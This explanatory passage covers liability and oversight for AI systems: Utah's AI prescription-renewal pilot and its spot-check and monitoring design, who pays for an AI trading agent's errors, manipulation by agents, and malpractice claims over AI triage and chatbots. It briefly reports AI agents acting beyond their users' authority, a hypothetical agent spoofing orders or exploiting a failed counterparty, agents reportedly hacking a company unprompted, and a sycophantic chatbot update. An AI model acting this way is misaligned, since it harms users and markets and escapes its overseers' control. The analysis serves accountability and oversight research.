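After the first phase, the software can send renewals straight to pharmacies. Under the agreement, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the renewals are sent, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that only 10% of cases are checked in the second phase, which would leave about 900 of every 1,000 decisions unread. Unless the parties have amended it, the agreement is the better source.

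Spot checks are good at measuring a common problem but slow to find a rare one. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 contain a serious error. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10. Over six months that chance rises to about 95%, but by then 60 patients have received a bad renewal. A 10% sample raises the first-month chance to about 65%.

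A company can improve these odds by choosing some cases deliberately. For instance, physicians could read more renewals of blood thinners and fewer of vitamins, or more cases in which the patient changed an answer. They would still need a random sample, because the software may be wrong about which cases are risky.

Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every patient interaction and flag possible errors. This model would cover far more cases than a physician could, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. The agreement requires the system to log every decision point, so if a physician later discovers a bad renewal, the company can search the logs for other patients who gave the same answer.

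The agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined the medical board's request for an immediate suspension, pointing out that a physician still reviewed every refill. That defence was fair at the time, but it will no longer apply once the second phase begins. Even if the state ends the pilot, a patient who has already received a 90-day supply by mistake may keep taking the pills until somebody calls.

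Nolla's pilot has a faster safeguard. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and its software must then return to full physician review. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the medical board will also oversee the prescription reviews. The automatic return is valuable because nobody has to argue for suspending the pilot while patients are at risk. However, it starts only when the company learns that something has gone wrong.

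### Independent evaluation and the pilot's status

In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the pilot for having little pre-launch evidence and no plans for independent evaluation. Utah has since started a third-party evaluation of the pilot and of the data Doctronic reports. The state announced this evaluation in its slides for the medical board, but the slides contain no results.

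Utah also introduced outside evaluators with its new pilots in October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Under the state's rules, they will vet new proposals, and independent auditors will examine decision logs and test the guardrails. Because the auditors will see the logs, their work should be more informative than another agreement rate. They could check, for example, whether the software asked every patient on a particular drug about the right side effect. To find errors in what patients reported, they would also need medical records or follow-up calls.

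The move to automatic renewals has taken longer than Doctronic expected. In July, AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to make it soon, but in October physicians were still approving every renewal. The pilot's 12-month term ended that month. In late October, the state said it still had to decide whether to continue the pilot, so the pilot's legal status going into December depends on whether the state granted an extension. Either way, the evidence published so far comes from renewals that a physician checked first, so it can't show how the software performs alone.

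### Incidents without a denominator

After about three months, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. That is good news, but calculating an error rate would require both the number of errors and the number of decisions in which an error could have occurred.

Suppose one company reports 10 serious errors in a million decisions and another reports 2 in 10,000. The second company's error rate is 20 times higher (1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 100,000). A public incident database, such as the OECD's, can collect both companies' errors and still make the first company look worse, because it doesn't count the decisions that went well.

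Even a published total may be the wrong denominator for an error rate. Dividing erroneous trades by Robinhood's nearly 30 million daily agent transactions, most of which are probably not trades, would make agents look much safer than they are. Erroneous trades should be divided by the number of orders, and a rate that covers errors of omission should also count the times an agent should have acted but didn't.

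The numerator of an error rate is hard to count too. A customer may never notice an erroneous trade that made money, and a patient who has a bad reaction may call their own doctor instead of Doctronic. The agreement requires the company to report adverse outcomes only when it becomes aware of them. If it hears about one in ten of these outcomes, five reports would mean about 50 patients harmed. Publicity can also inflate the count, since a strange transfer of $250,000 gets far more attention than a thousand small mistakes.

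Utah is better placed than most to solve this problem. Doctronic must tell the state each month how many renewals its software accepted, how many it denied, and how many of each a physician reviewed, which gives the state a usable denominator. To get a reliable numerator, the state could call a random sample of patients a few weeks after their renewals and ask what happened. If 3,000 such calls revealed no serious harm, it could rule out a rate of serious harm above about one in 1,000, provided that harmed patients were as likely to answer as everyone else.

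## Who pays for an erroneous trade

Suppose a customer wants to buy $400 worth of a stock priced at $20 a share, but her agent confuses dollars with shares and buys 400 shares for $8,000. By the time she notices, the price has fallen to $18, and she sells all 400 shares for $7,200. She has lost $800, but she would have lost $40 anyway on the 20 shares she wanted, so the error cost her $760.

She could try to recover that money from her broker, the company that built the agent, whoever sold her the shares, or an insurer. In the United States, she would probably pay for the error herself.

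### The broker's terms

Robinhood tells customers, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and accepts no responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions. Its support pages add that "all investment decisions are yours". Under these terms, if a customer asks her agent to buy 20 shares and it buys 400, the purchase counts as her decision.

Finder compared the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Public makes customers solely responsible for verifying an agent's instructions before they activate it. Webull makes customers responsible for checking order details, and its agents connect directly to the customer's main account, so a faulty order can draw on all the money there. Coinbase also sells a separate product called Coinbase Advisor as a registered fiduciary, which means it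 must put clients' interests first. Its customers still take full responsibility for their trading, though they must also approve every action.

Brokers have a fair reason for such terms. If the price had risen to $22, the same error would have earned the customer an extra $760. A broker that refunded losses from errors would have to cover those losses while customers kept any gains. A customer could also disown any losing trade if her instruction was vague, by saying she had meant something else.

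But the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term in which a customer waives a broker's compliance with the Act or the rules under it. A broker that broke one of those rules can't use a clause like "you assume all risk" as a defense, though the customer would still have to show that the breach caused her loss.

She would probably have to argue this in private arbitration. Robinhood's ordinary customer agreement has an arbitration clause, and Robinhood applied it to disputes over the agent that its own employees tested. Arbitrators often don't explain their decisions in detail, and those decisions don't bind other arbitrators, so the first disputes over agents may do little to settle later customers' disputes.

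### What SIPC insures

Most American brokers belong to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers when a brokerage firm fails and their assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash. If the customer's broker failed and her 400 shares were missing, SIPC would try to restore them.

Here the broker is solvent and the shares arrived in her account as ordered, although she didn't want most of them. According to Finder, SIPC doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice, so it wouldn't pay any of the $760.

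A broker may also carry liability insurance, but that pays only what the broker legally owes, so the customer must first establish that the broker owes her something.

### When payment rules help

American bank customers have much better protection when a thief takes their money. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning about the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if she reports it later, and she may lose more if she ignores a bank statement for over 60 days.

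These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave her card or password to, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, this exclusion applies even when the person exceeds their permission. If she lends her card to a cousin to withdraw $100 and he withdraws $1,000, she bears the whole loss.

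A bank could make the same argument if the customer gives an AI agent her bank login to pay a $40 bill and it pays $4,000. The argument doesn't fit exactly, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. But the bank could then say that the customer made the transfer herself, using the agent as a tool.

The customer has a stronger claim if she told the bank to stop accepting the agent's instructions and it kept accepting them. Her claim is also stronger if a criminal tricks the agent into revealing her password and then uses it himself, since the commentary treats a password obtained by fraud as stolen. The outcome is less clear if the criminal only persuades the agent to send him the money.

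None of this applies to her 400 shares. Regulation E excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a broker regulated by the SEC, and has a similar exclusion for commodities. Congress had left securities trading to securities regulators, and a refund rule written for payments would fit it badly. A bank can reverse a mistaken $4,000 payment by returning the money, but reversing a share purchase after the price has moved means deciding who takes the gain or loss.

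### Whether the trade binds the customer

A person's responsibility for a deal made by her human agent depends on the agent's authority. A customer who privately tells her agent to spend no more than $400 can still owe $8,000 if she led the seller to believe that the agent could spend that much. This doctrine, called *apparent authority*, protects people who can't see the private instruction.

An AI system isn't an agent in this legal sense because it isn't a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A court would therefore probably treat the order much as if the customer had typed the wrong number herself. Applying the rule on apparent authority by analogy would give the same result, since she connected the system to her account and let the broker accept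 its orders.

American statutes on electronic transactions support the same conclusion. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect just because an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no one reviewed what they did.

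The state law lets individuals undo some errors, but only those they make themselves when dealing with someone else's automated system. Here the customer's own software made the error. Both statutes also largely exclude matters under the commercial code's article on investment securities, but that makes little difference to this trade because the article doesn't require a signed contract for a sale of shares.

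Recovering the money from the seller is even less likely. A one-sided mistake usually undoes a contract only if the other party knew of the mistake or had good reason to suspect it. Someone who sold 400 shares at the market price of $20 had no reason to suspect a mistake and wouldn't know who the buyer was. Exchanges also have no reason to cancel a trade at the market price.

### Quoine v B2C2

The seller has a weaker case when the price itself is absurd. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020) is the leading decision on such a trade between computer programs.

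Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. On April 19, 2017, an oversight at Quoine stopped its quoting program from receiving prices from other markets, and most of the usual orders disappeared. The exchange's software then wrongly liquidated some customers' leveraged positions, buying ether with their bitcoin at the best price on offer.

The only offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had priced ether at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin, when the market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

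Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the contracts were void because its customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 must have known this.

But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades at the time. The majority of the court therefore looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, or learned before the trades. The programs were *deterministic*, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input, so their behaviour reflected his choices. The majority asked whether he had expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept the 10-bitcoin price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake.

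The programmer, a director of B2C2, had set the price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. The judges found that he had not foreseen these trades or designed the software to exploit anybody's error. By four to one, the court held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had breached its agreement by reversing them. It rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

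Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen immediately that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have let the reversal stand.

Under the majority's approach, traders do not have to guess after a trade whether a court will undo it. But a programmer's ignorance can then entitle a firm to keep a windfall that no human trader could have accepted in good conscience. Mance's approach avoids that, but judges would have to decide how far a price must be from the market price before everyone should recognise an error, which is easy at 250 times the market price but much harder at 1.3 times.

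The majority's test is harder to apply to language-model agents because the same prompt may produce different orders, so an order doesn't reflect a programmer's choice in the same way. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about a particular trade, and the customer may have written only "sell my ether at a good price". If the agent then detects that a buyer's software has failed and offers the ether at 250 times the market price, no human has the knowledge that the majority looked for. Mance's test would still work, because it doesn't depend on what the programmer knew earlier.

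Neither approach would help the customer with 400 shares, because her price was normal. A broker or other intermediary that undoes a trade for one customer may also owe damages to the trader on the other side, as Quoine did.

### What a broker must check

American regulators also require brokers to check orders, regardless of their terms of service. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed set limits on price, size or credit, or that appear to be duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

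Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule, for its faulty orders in 2012. Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost in trading. The SEC only needed to show that the firm's controls were inadequate, not that anyone at Knight had intended to trade wrongly. The penalty did not compensate investors who had traded at distorted prices.

An $8,000 order from a customer with $8,000 in her account wouldn't exceed a reasonable limit of this kind. The market access rule protects markets and brokers from orders that are far too large. It doesn't require the broker to know that the customer wanted only 20 shares.

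FINRA's Rule 3110 also gives brokers a broader duty to supervise their business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) warned that AI agents may act beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority", which describes the 400-share order well. It also warned that complicated reasoning can be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to require human oversight and how to track and restrict agents' actions.

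These are suggestions about agents that firms develop or use, and they don't entitle a customer to a refund. FINRA's position had changed little by October, when its chief information officer told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. That leaves open whether those obligations cover a customer's own agent.

A third duty, under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, requires a broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest. It doesn't apply if the customer chooses the trade and the broker only carries it out. Whether it covers an AI agent's trades therefore depends on whether the agent's choices are treated as the customer's or the broker's.

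### Whose tool is the agent?

Brokers answer that the agent is a third-party tool. That is reasonable when a customer connects her own chatbot, since she picked the model and wrote the instructions. Accepting orders from a program she found online doesn't make the broker its author.

The seven House Democrats who asked the SEC about correlated trading in June 2026 also challenged this position in the same letter to its chairman, Paul Atkins (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, they asked whether using a third-party agent could "alter, limit, or absolve" a broker's obligations, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as order-size limits, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. Requiring a dispute process might help the customer with 400 shares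 more than another risk warning would.

The lawmakers' letter urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software. According to Weigand (2025), in *AI Compliance Considerations*, the SEC had withdrawn that proposal in June 2025 and said it would issue a new one if it decided to regulate the area.

Atkins had until July 31 to reply, and in late August Finder wrote that nobody had reported a public response. The SEC's other statements give only a general idea of its position. Atkins had said in March that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*. Jarvis (2026) reports that in October the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands".

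Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) describes the SEC's plans to check whether firms' use of AI matches their public claims, and whether algorithms produce advice that suits the investor. A broker that advertises strong controls over agents could therefore face questions from examiners if those controls don't work. But examiners apply existing duties, and the lawmakers ask in their letter whether those duties cover third-party agents.

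Lawyers at Husch Blackwell expect that the SEC may settle the question case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation to follow (*Agents at the Gate*, LexBlog, 2026). They note that the question is especially difficult when a firm builds the pathway that lets software place orders.

The brokers' argument is much weaker for agents inside their own apps. Robinhood's in-app agents come ready to scan the market and trade, using tools and an interface that the company supplies. In its agreement for employee testers, Robinhood called its agent "a first-party experience" that runs on a third-party language model. In the same agreement, Robinhood says that it neither writes nor endorses the agent's responses and that the user directs the strategy. Yet its customer page for these agents carries the disclaimer that Robinhood doesn't control or supervise third-party agents.

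This difference could decide who pays for the 400-share error. If a broker's employee mishears "$400" on the phone as "400 shares", the broker has failed to carry out the customer's order and would normally correct the mistake at its own expense. If an in-app agent is part of the broker's service, the mistake looks very similar when the agent confuses dollars with shares. The customer could point to Robinhood's own log of what she typed and what the agent ordered. Her argument would be much harder to make if she had connected a chatbot herself, because the broker would have received a valid order for 400 shares and executed it exactly.

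Best-interest rules would help less with this error. Ford, for example, might be a suitable share for her, but the agent bought 20 times too much of it.

### Britain's senior managers

British regulators have said more explicitly that a firm can't pass its responsibility to a supplier. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA expects a regulated firm and its senior managers to remain responsible for compliance whether they built or bought an AI system. Poultney (2026) reports that in early November the FCA and three other regulators said organisations deploying AI agents remain responsible for their use under existing law.

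The *Senior Managers Regime* makes executives personally accountable. Firms must assign areas of their business to named executives. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can take action against the responsible executive, but it must show that the executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An executive who switched on an agent without testing it could face action, while one who tested it, set limits and monitored the results might have a good defence even if customers lost money.

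In October, the FCA said, without adding new rules, that senior managers should seek expertise when they need it and that human oversight should be more than a formality, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was in charge of it, which left staff with no clear way to escalate problems.

The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, supports keeping this framework but warns that it could become harder to prove who was accountable and that a customer gave informed consent. The review describes five roles for the person using an AI system, from operating it as a tool to observing it act within agreed limits. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, firms and individuals in the observer role "remain accountable for outcomes" even when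 they can't directly control how a model behaves or changes.

Most firms may not have reached that point. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cites a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

Personal accountability gives executives a reason to prevent errors, but fining them doesn't compensate the customer. A British customer would first complain to the firm and could then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a regulated firm to pay compensation. This works only if her complaint is about a regulated firm. If she places the trade herself because a general chatbot recommended it, the broker may have done nothing wrong and the chatbot company may not be regulated.

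The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament in October that tools giving general information rather than individual recommendations currently fall outside regulation, and that the boundary may eventually need to move. Only 40% of consumers know that they have no recourse after acting on advice from such tools, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

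Agents that place trades are harder to keep outside the regulatory boundary than chatbots that only answer questions. The FCA has warned that whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA examine consumers' use of general-purpose models within three to six months, then decide whether to amend its guidance or ask the government to change the boundary. The FCA has also told firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

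### Claims against the developer

The last party that might have to pay is the company that built the model. AI developers usually limit their liability in their terms, but in November 2026 a senior enforcement lawyer for New York State cautioned that an agent's terms might not fully shield its makers if it mishandles users' money. Hill (2026) reports that the lawyer suggested product liability as one possible route for consumer lawsuits.

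That is a warning about what courts might do. The customer would first have to persuade a court that an AI agent is a product rather than a service. She would then face the *economic loss rule*, under which American product liability generally covers injuries and damage to other property but not purely financial losses like her $760. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product but doesn't cover such losses either.

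She might do better with a claim that the developer misled her. If the developer advertised that the agent reliably keeps to a dollar budget, but knew that the agent often confused dollars with shares, consumer protection law might apply, and her loss wouldn't need to be physical. But a lawsuit over the design of a language model would cost far more than she could win for a $760 loss. Such claims make sense mainly when thousands of customers have lost money to the same fault and can sue together, or when a state brings the case.

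### Manipulation without intent

An agent can also harm other traders by manipulating the market. Suppose it offers to sell 5,000 shares, waits for the price to fall, buys 400 and then cancels the offer. If it never meant to sell the 5,000, this looks like *spoofing*, which American commodities law defines as making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before execution.

Prosecutors have used a program's design to prove such intent in automated trading. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, in the first American criminal trial for spoofing. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as decoys. As in *Quoine*, the evidence was about what a human wanted when the code was written.

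A customer who told her agent only to make money has not told it to manipulate the market. LexBlog points out that the main American prohibitions on manipulation assume a person with the required state of mind, and that it is unclear who that would be when an agent acts on its own logic. The agent's written reasoning might mention cancelling the order, but that can't show that the customer or the developer intended it. *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, by Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, raises the same problem in discussing the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. Hall asks what could replace proof of intent if no person is behind a financial crime.

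The main American anti-fraud rule for commodities covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, although spoofing itself still requires intent. Under the anti-fraud rule, a customer who sees her AI agent repeatedly place and cancel large orders, and leaves it running because it is profitable, would be much more exposed to liability than one who never noticed.

Robinhood's employee agreement makes the tester responsible for manipulative trading by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". Such a clause can determine who reimburses whom, but a prosecutor still has to prove intent.

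British law relies less on intent. The FCA can bring a civil case over trading that sends a false signal about supply, demand or price, without proving that anyone meant to mislead the market. The FCA can therefore act more easily against an agent's user, but it may also punish a customer who did not know what the agent was doing.

Brokers have their own duty to monitor customers' orders for manipulation, whether a person or an agent placed them. This duty applies even if the broker doesn't supervise the customer's agent. FINRA criticises firms that don't look for suspicious patterns across several customers or over several days. It can penalise a broker for inadequate surveillance without proving that anyone intended to manipulate the market. If the broker's surveillance was reasonable and no person had the required intent, American authorities may have nobody to punish.

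## Who answers for a missed diagnosis

American product liability law covers bodily injury but not most trading losses, so an injured patient can sue more parties than the investor who lost $760 could. Her case may still be harder to win, because she was already ill and has to show that the error made her worse.

Suppose a 50-year-old woman has a fever, fast breathing and some confusion. She has sepsis, but an AI system classifies her as a flu patient who can wait. She gets antibiotics eight hours late, and surgeons have to amputate her leg. The wrong classification might have reached her through a doctor who accepted it, a hospital that let software sort its patients, or a chatbot she consulted at home.

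### What she has to prove

To win a malpractice case, the patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the treatment fell below the standard of care, and that this caused her injury. The *standard of care* is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the same position. A wrong diagnosis alone doesn't prove negligence, since early sepsis can look like flu. She needs an expert witness to testify that a competent doctor would have noticed her confusion and fast breathing and tested for sepsis.

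Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose prompt antibiotics would have given her an 80% chance of keeping the leg. The delay then probably caused the loss, which is enough to prove causation in a civil case. If her chance with prompt treatment was only 40%, she would probably have lost the leg anyway, and under the traditional rule she gets nothing. Some states instead compensate patients for a lost chance. If the delay cut her chance from 40% to 10%, and a court values the leg at $1 million, she receives 30% of that, or $300,000.

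She could sue the developer for negligence or for a defective product. A product claim requires her to show that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate, and that this caused the injury. A system that misses 5% of sepsis cases isn't defective merely because hers was one of them. Courts in many states ask whether the developer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. She has a good argument if one extra question about confusion would have caught her case, but a weaker one if the only fix was a lower threshold that doubled the false alarms.

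### The doctor who accepted the advice

A doctor owes a patient the same duty with or without software. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that providers in most American states remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use. If a competent doctor would have recognised the woman's symptoms, the software's low-risk rating is a weak defence.

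A doctor has a better defence if they could not have seen the fault. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may have no way to check. A court could reasonably excuse a doctor for missing such a fault. It might be less forgiving if the decisive facts were on the screen, even though radiologists in the mammogram experiment often followed suggestions that contradicted the image in front of them.

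The hospital usually shares the liability if it employs the doctor, because employers answer for their employees' negligence at work.

The developer is harder to hold liable. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, which courts developed for drugs and devices, a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor generally doesn't have to warn the patient. In an opinion piece, KevinMD (2026) also argues that vendors design their contract terms to leave liability with the clinician, citing disclaimers such as "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions."

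The patient never signed those terms, but they can still affect her case. *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a wrongful-death case that reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023, involved a program that screened people for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That ruling covers one agreement in one state. It would also apply poorly to software that makes the final decision itself, whatever its licence says.

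### Exposed either way

A doctor can also face a claim for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. If the software had flagged the woman's sepsis and the doctor had dismissed the alert, her lawyers would show the jury a record of that alert from hours earlier.

That record can be misleading. Even fairly accurate software can raise mostly false alarms, as in the earlier triage example. A doctor who dismisses an alarm after finding no other sign of illness will usually be right, but juries only hear about the cases where the doctor was wrong.

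*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by asking 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or cancer. Everyone read the same account of the error, but the researchers varied what the AI had found and what participants knew about its accuracy. The table gives the share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, which the researchers treated as siding with the patient.

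| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of people siding with the patient was 23 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. But when both missed it, the radiologist had no clear protection compared with using no AI. A radiologist who cares only about avoiding lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow every AI alarm, including false ones.

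In the brain bleed case, participants who knew that half of the alarms were false were much less harsh on a radiologist who had rejected one. The effect was smaller in the cancer case and could have been due to chance. Hospitals that track how often their alerts are wrong may therefore help their doctors' legal defence as well as their patients.

In an earlier experiment on treatment rather than diagnosis, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When it recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care received no similar benefit. Doctors may thus be safest when the AI recommends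 standard care, although they need its advice least in those cases.

Participants in both experiments read short scenarios, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The percentages are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of a doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit.

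### The hospital that let software sort its patients

Now suppose the woman reaches an emergency department where software assigns every patient's place in the queue. It puts her near the back, and no nurse reviews the ranking. No employee assessed her symptoms, so she can't blame one for misjudging them.

She can still sue the hospital for its own negligence. According to Medical Economics (2025), hospitals have duties to validate AI tools, train staff, audit results and manage patients' consent, and they face claims if they fail to vet and govern the tools properly. Her lawyers would ask whether the hospital had tested the software on its own patients, who chose the threshold, and what staff were supposed to do if a waiting patient got worse. Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold without checking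 it would have trouble defending that choice.

She may also find stronger evidence than a patient suing one doctor would. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide presentation for the nurses' insurer NSO, lists among other concerns that AI errors may spread across many patients. If the software regularly underrated confused patients, the hospital's records could show the pattern, and she could then ask why the hospital hadn't noticed it.

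The federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 gives the patient another possible claim. It requires nearly every American hospital with an emergency department to offer an appropriate screening examination to anyone who comes in for treatment. The regulations require a qualified individual to conduct the examination, and a triage ranking doesn't count as one. If the patient gave up and left before anyone examined her, she could argue that the hospital never screened her. But courts have generally read the law as a duty to screen similar patients alike rather than a guarantee of a correct diagnosis. A hospital that used the same software for every patient would probably rely on that reading.

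Her claim against the developer is stronger here than in the doctor's case. The learned intermediary doctrine assumes that a professional stands between the product and the patient, and here nobody did. The developer would probably reply that the hospital had ignored instructions to keep a nurse in charge, but it couldn't make that argument if it had sold the product for unsupervised use.

### When federal review blocks a lawsuit

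A developer may have a further defence if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its product. Federal law stops states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and a jury verdict under state law can count as such a requirement.

How far a manufacturer is protected from patients' claims depends on the type of review its device went through. *Premarket approval*, the strictest, requires the manufacturer to prove the device is safe and effective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this approval blocked most of a patient's claims over a heart catheter that had burst. Most AI devices go through *510(k) clearance*, which mainly requires the manufacturer to show the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a device cleared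 this way, reasoning that the review was about equivalence rather than safety.

The difficult cases are new kinds of device with moderate risk, which fall between the two. They can use the *De Novo* pathway, in which the FDA reviews safety and sets special conditions for that type of device. LumineticsCore, the retinal software, took this route in 2018. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), which concerned a glucose monitor, the manufacturer argued that De Novo authorisation should also block state claims, and a federal court in Louisiana largely agreed. Medical Economics notes that the case could have major implications for AI devices, since many use the same pathway. But this is one trial court's decision, and other courts are free to disagree.

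Even after premarket approval, a patient can sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law recognises a matching duty. The woman might have a claim if the developer sold a version of the software other than the one the FDA had reviewed.

Some hospital software needs no FDA review because, under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets certain conditions. It can't analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendation independently rather than rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance and said it wouldn't normally enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. It is still harder for emergency software to qualify for the exemption, because a doctor may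 not have time to review its reasoning.

Epic's first sepsis model had no FDA clearance and was subject only to hospitals' own governance, according to a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). A developer in this position can't use federal approval to block a lawsuit. But to qualify for the exemption, the developer has to leave the judgement to a professional, which supports the defence that succeeded in Alabama.

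The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. Whether a general chatbot is a device depends largely on whether its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A disclaimer is evidence against that intent, though marketing can be evidence for it. The rules may change again, since Bettelheim reports that the FDA is weighing whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework.

### The patient who asked a chatbot

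The woman describes her symptoms to a chatbot at home, and it tells her to rest. Until she goes to a hospital, she has no doctor or hospital to sue, so her claim is against the developer. *Winters v. OpenAI*, the Florida pastor's lawsuit over the advice ChatGPT gave him for months before he had blood clots in his lungs, could become an early test of such claims. He accuses the company of negligence, defective product design and the unlicensed practice of medicine, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

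To win on negligence, Winters has to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in building or releasing the chatbot and that this failure caused his injury. Causation may be difficult to prove, because his own doctors thought some clots might have formed before his weeks in the recliner. California also reduces damages by the plaintiff's share of fault. If a jury valued his injuries at $1 million and found him 40% responsible for not seeing a doctor, he would receive $600,000.

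The design claim depends on whether a chatbot's answer is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an unrelated case despite its name, two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. Neither decision binds the California state court hearing Winters's case.

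If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, California law would help Winters. Once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Winters could point to the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, which Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) also mentions. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and the worst advice he describes came in June and July. He would need evidence that the problem persisted or that another feature, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations, caused his injury.

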